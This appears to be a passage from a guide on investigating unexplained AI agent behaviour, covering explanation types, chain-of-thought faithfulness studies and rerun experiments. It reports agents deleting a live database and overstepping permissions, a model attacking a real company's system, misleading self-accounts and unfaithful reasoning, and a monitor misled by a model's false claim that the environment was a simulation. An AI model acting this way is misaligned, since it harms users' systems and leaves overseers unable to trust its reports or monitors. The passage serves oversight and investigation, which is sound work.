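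A team that would rather not investigate its own model can also choose a low *p*, and the formula will make that guess look like a calculation. Someone outside the team should check the guesses before the decision, and the team should later compare them with the results of inquiries. If the team gave 20 cases a *p* of 0.6 and only five problems turned out to be real, its guesses are too high.

This comparison can correct guesses only about cases that somebody investigated. If the team wrongly believes that a kind of behaviour is harmless, it will keep ranking such cases low and never discover the mistake. It should therefore spend some of its time, perhaps a tenth, on cases chosen at random from those that failed the test. If it investigated three a month and found nothing serious in a year, or 36 cases, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would suggest that fewer than about 8 per cent of the low-ranked cases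 are serious.

The team might end up investigating the verbal habit this way, and might find that it had set *L* too low. Seemingly trivial references to goblins by OpenAI's models led investigators to a reward whose effects had spread well beyond the personality it was meant for. If *L* were $20,000 instead of $2,000, the inquiry in the table would be worth more than twice its cost.

### Three ways to answer "why?"

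If the team asks why the agent deleted the database, a developer could give any of the three kinds of answer that Kahneman and Miller describe.

| Way of answering | Example | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deny that the event was abnormal | "Agents clear databases in most of our test sessions." | Whether they should, and why this agent did it to a live one |
| Supply a missing fact | "A note in the project told agents to remove old records." | Whether the note covered live records |
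| Supply a missing causal link | "When a query comes back empty, the agent assumes the database is broken and rebuilds it." | Why it did so during a freeze |

Any of these answers can remove surprise. That may be enough in conversation, but it doesn't tell a reviewer whether the answer is true or the behaviour was acceptable. Even if the developer's causal link is correct, an agent that rebuilds live databases during a freeze is still unfit for the job.

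People can become less surprised by an event without getting an answer from somebody else. Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, found that students rated odd events less surprising if they had first written down any explanation they could think of. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, a chapter on accident investigation, borrows a remark from Nietzsche to say that investigators tend to stop at the first interpretation that explains the unknown in familiar terms.

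Software monitors can make the same mistake. After Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software during a test, one of Anthropic's monitors reviewed the transcript and flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model's reasoning had filled in a missing fact with the false claim that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor accepted the claim. When Anthropic gave it the instructions, actions and results without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

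Before closing a case, a reviewer should therefore record separately whether the explanation is true and whether the behaviour was acceptable given that explanation. The reviewer should judge acceptability against the written specification or, if none applies, the standard of a competent person.

### What a model's own account is worth

After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, he questioned the agent, as most people would. According to Fortune, it admitted to running unauthorised commands and to panicking when queries came back empty. It also told him that rolling the database back would not restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

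Nothing in the exchange shows that panic caused the deletion. "I panicked" sounds like an explanation because people do panic. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely rationalises an action and the reason for which someone performed it. Only the second kind of reason helps to cause the action, and a fluent account can give either kind.

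A model's account of its answer is *faithful* if it reveals what actually shaped that answer. Researchers test for this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

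Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a reviewer shouldn't take detail as a sign of honesty. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

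Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4 per cent for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent for hints stating that the model had given the same answer before.

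These rates are uncertain because they depend on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in the earlier one, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge more generous. Classifying the same responses in a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and one model's rate from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent.

A reviewer who reads only the final answer will miss most of the evidence of the hint. A rough keyword count found signs of it in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question rarely lists everything that influenced it.

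Hint tests may also make reasoning traces look less faithful than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, as is more likely in a long coding job than in a multiple-choice question. But it cites evidence, too, that models often keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

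Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a different approach. If an explanation is faithful, it should help somebody predict what the model will do next. They had 18 models make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

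(accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations gave predictors useful information.

However, much of that information was also available from other models. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's explanation seems to contain some information about the model that outsiders can't provide, but an overseer could get most of the benefit by asking a different model to guess why it gave its answer.

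Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A misleading explanation is worse than none if people trust it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations made people more accurate at predicting a model's answers and more confident in their predictions. Mayne and colleagues also point out that their models had no clear incentive to misreport. A model under investigation may have one, because it may be describing behaviour that its training discouraged.

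A different model asked to explain an action may also justify it when it was wrong. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older language models explained an agent's actions, including 20 that were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19. According to the paper, the models did this without questioning the action because the request invited a justification. An investigator should probably ask whether an action was right before asking why it was taken.

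A model's account is therefore a good source of hypotheses, and reviewers should collect it early. But they shouldn't close a serious case based on that account alone. Anthropic relied on such an account to explain its cybersecurity incidents, and later withdrew the explanation.

### Testing an explanation

Several explanations usually fit the same transcript. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that an agent that deletes files without being asked may be pursuing an aim that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so the team needs a way to tell which one applies.

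A true explanation should predict new cases. If the agent deletes databases because it takes an empty query result as a sign that the data is broken, it should also delete them in other sessions where queries return nothing, and rarely when queries return data. Reviewers should write down the prediction before they check those sessions. They should also have a colleague make predictions without seeing the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did, because anyone who knows that the agent has deleted one database might guess the other deletions without it.

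*Changing the supposed cause should change the behaviour.* The team can rerun the session on a copy of the database, half the time with empty query results and half the time with normal ones. If the agent deletes the copy in 12 of 20 runs with empty results and in 1 of 20 with normal results, the explanation has strong support. A model's own account can suggest what to change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edit an input in a way they expect to change their answer, and the researchers check whether the answer changes.

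Testing an explanation for rare behaviour takes many more runs. Suppose the agent deletes the database in only 5 per cent of reruns, and the team sees no deletions in 20 runs after removing the supposed cause. Even if the change had done nothing, that would happen 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). The team would need about 60 runs without a deletion to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

A single transcript can mislead in the same way. In one, Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. But when investigators restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

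The inquiry should also rule out a rival explanation. Anthropic's reruns of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company help to distinguish whether the model did not take seriously enough that the target was real or assumed it had permission.

| What investigators added | Runs in which the model acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
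| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, which counts heavily against the first explanation. The notices made a large difference, but they don't fully establish the second explanation, because a notice forbidding access is also a new instruction, and the model might obey it without ever having thought about permission. The model raised the question of ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. When investigators asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75 per cent of the time, but it conceded every time that it did not when they then asked who had given it permission.

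A developer may not need to know whether a model assumed it had permission or never considered the question, since training it to check would address both. Reviewers need to rule out only the competing explanations that would lead to a different remedy. Even this may sometimes be impossible. For example, none of the experimental designs in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* could show whether a deceptive aim was the model's own or came from outside it.

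The amount of testing should depend on the stakes. For a verbal habit, one successful prediction may be enough. A team should want all three tests before giving an agent access to a live database again. Reruns are never perfect copies, however. Anthropic's investigators had to simulate the responses of outside systems, and the restarted models may have continued partly because the transcript already contained harmful actions.

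### Leaving unexplained cases open

If no explanation passes the tests, the case should stay open. A team that closes it because months have gone by, or because the behaviour hasn't recurred, is accepting the behaviour without an explanation.

One objection is that open cases would pile up until they overwhelmed the reviewers. If a team opens 40 inquiries a month and can explain only 30, it will have 120 unexplained cases after a year and 240 after two.

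The team can keep a case open without working on it. They can mark it inactive, record what they have ruled out, and leave it until the behaviour recurs or somebody has a new idea. If checking each open case takes ten minutes a month, checking 120 takes 20 hours a month, an eighth of one reviewer's time. The team can also merge cases of the same behaviour, such as flattery, into one inquiry.

The restrictions are a bigger burden, so a strict rule could produce worse explanations than a lax one. If an agent can't use live databases until somebody explains the deletion, its developers will want the case closed, and reviewers will feel pressure to accept the first plausible answer.

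The team can relieve some of that pressure by changing the restriction while keeping the case open. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reading of evidence, but it found that more training on respecting limits reduced the bias. A version of the model with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A developer with a partial remedy like this might reasonably restore some of an agent's access under closer monitoring, while recording that the cause is still unknown.

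If the backlog still grows, the team is demanding more explanations than it can get. It should open fewer inquiries, by requiring the value of each to exceed the effort it takes by a wider margin. Some behaviour will go unexamined, but reviewers will be able to see from the records that nobody investigated it. If the team instead closed cases without an explanation, the next reviewer to see the same behaviour would find an earlier case marked closed and assume that somebody had understood it.
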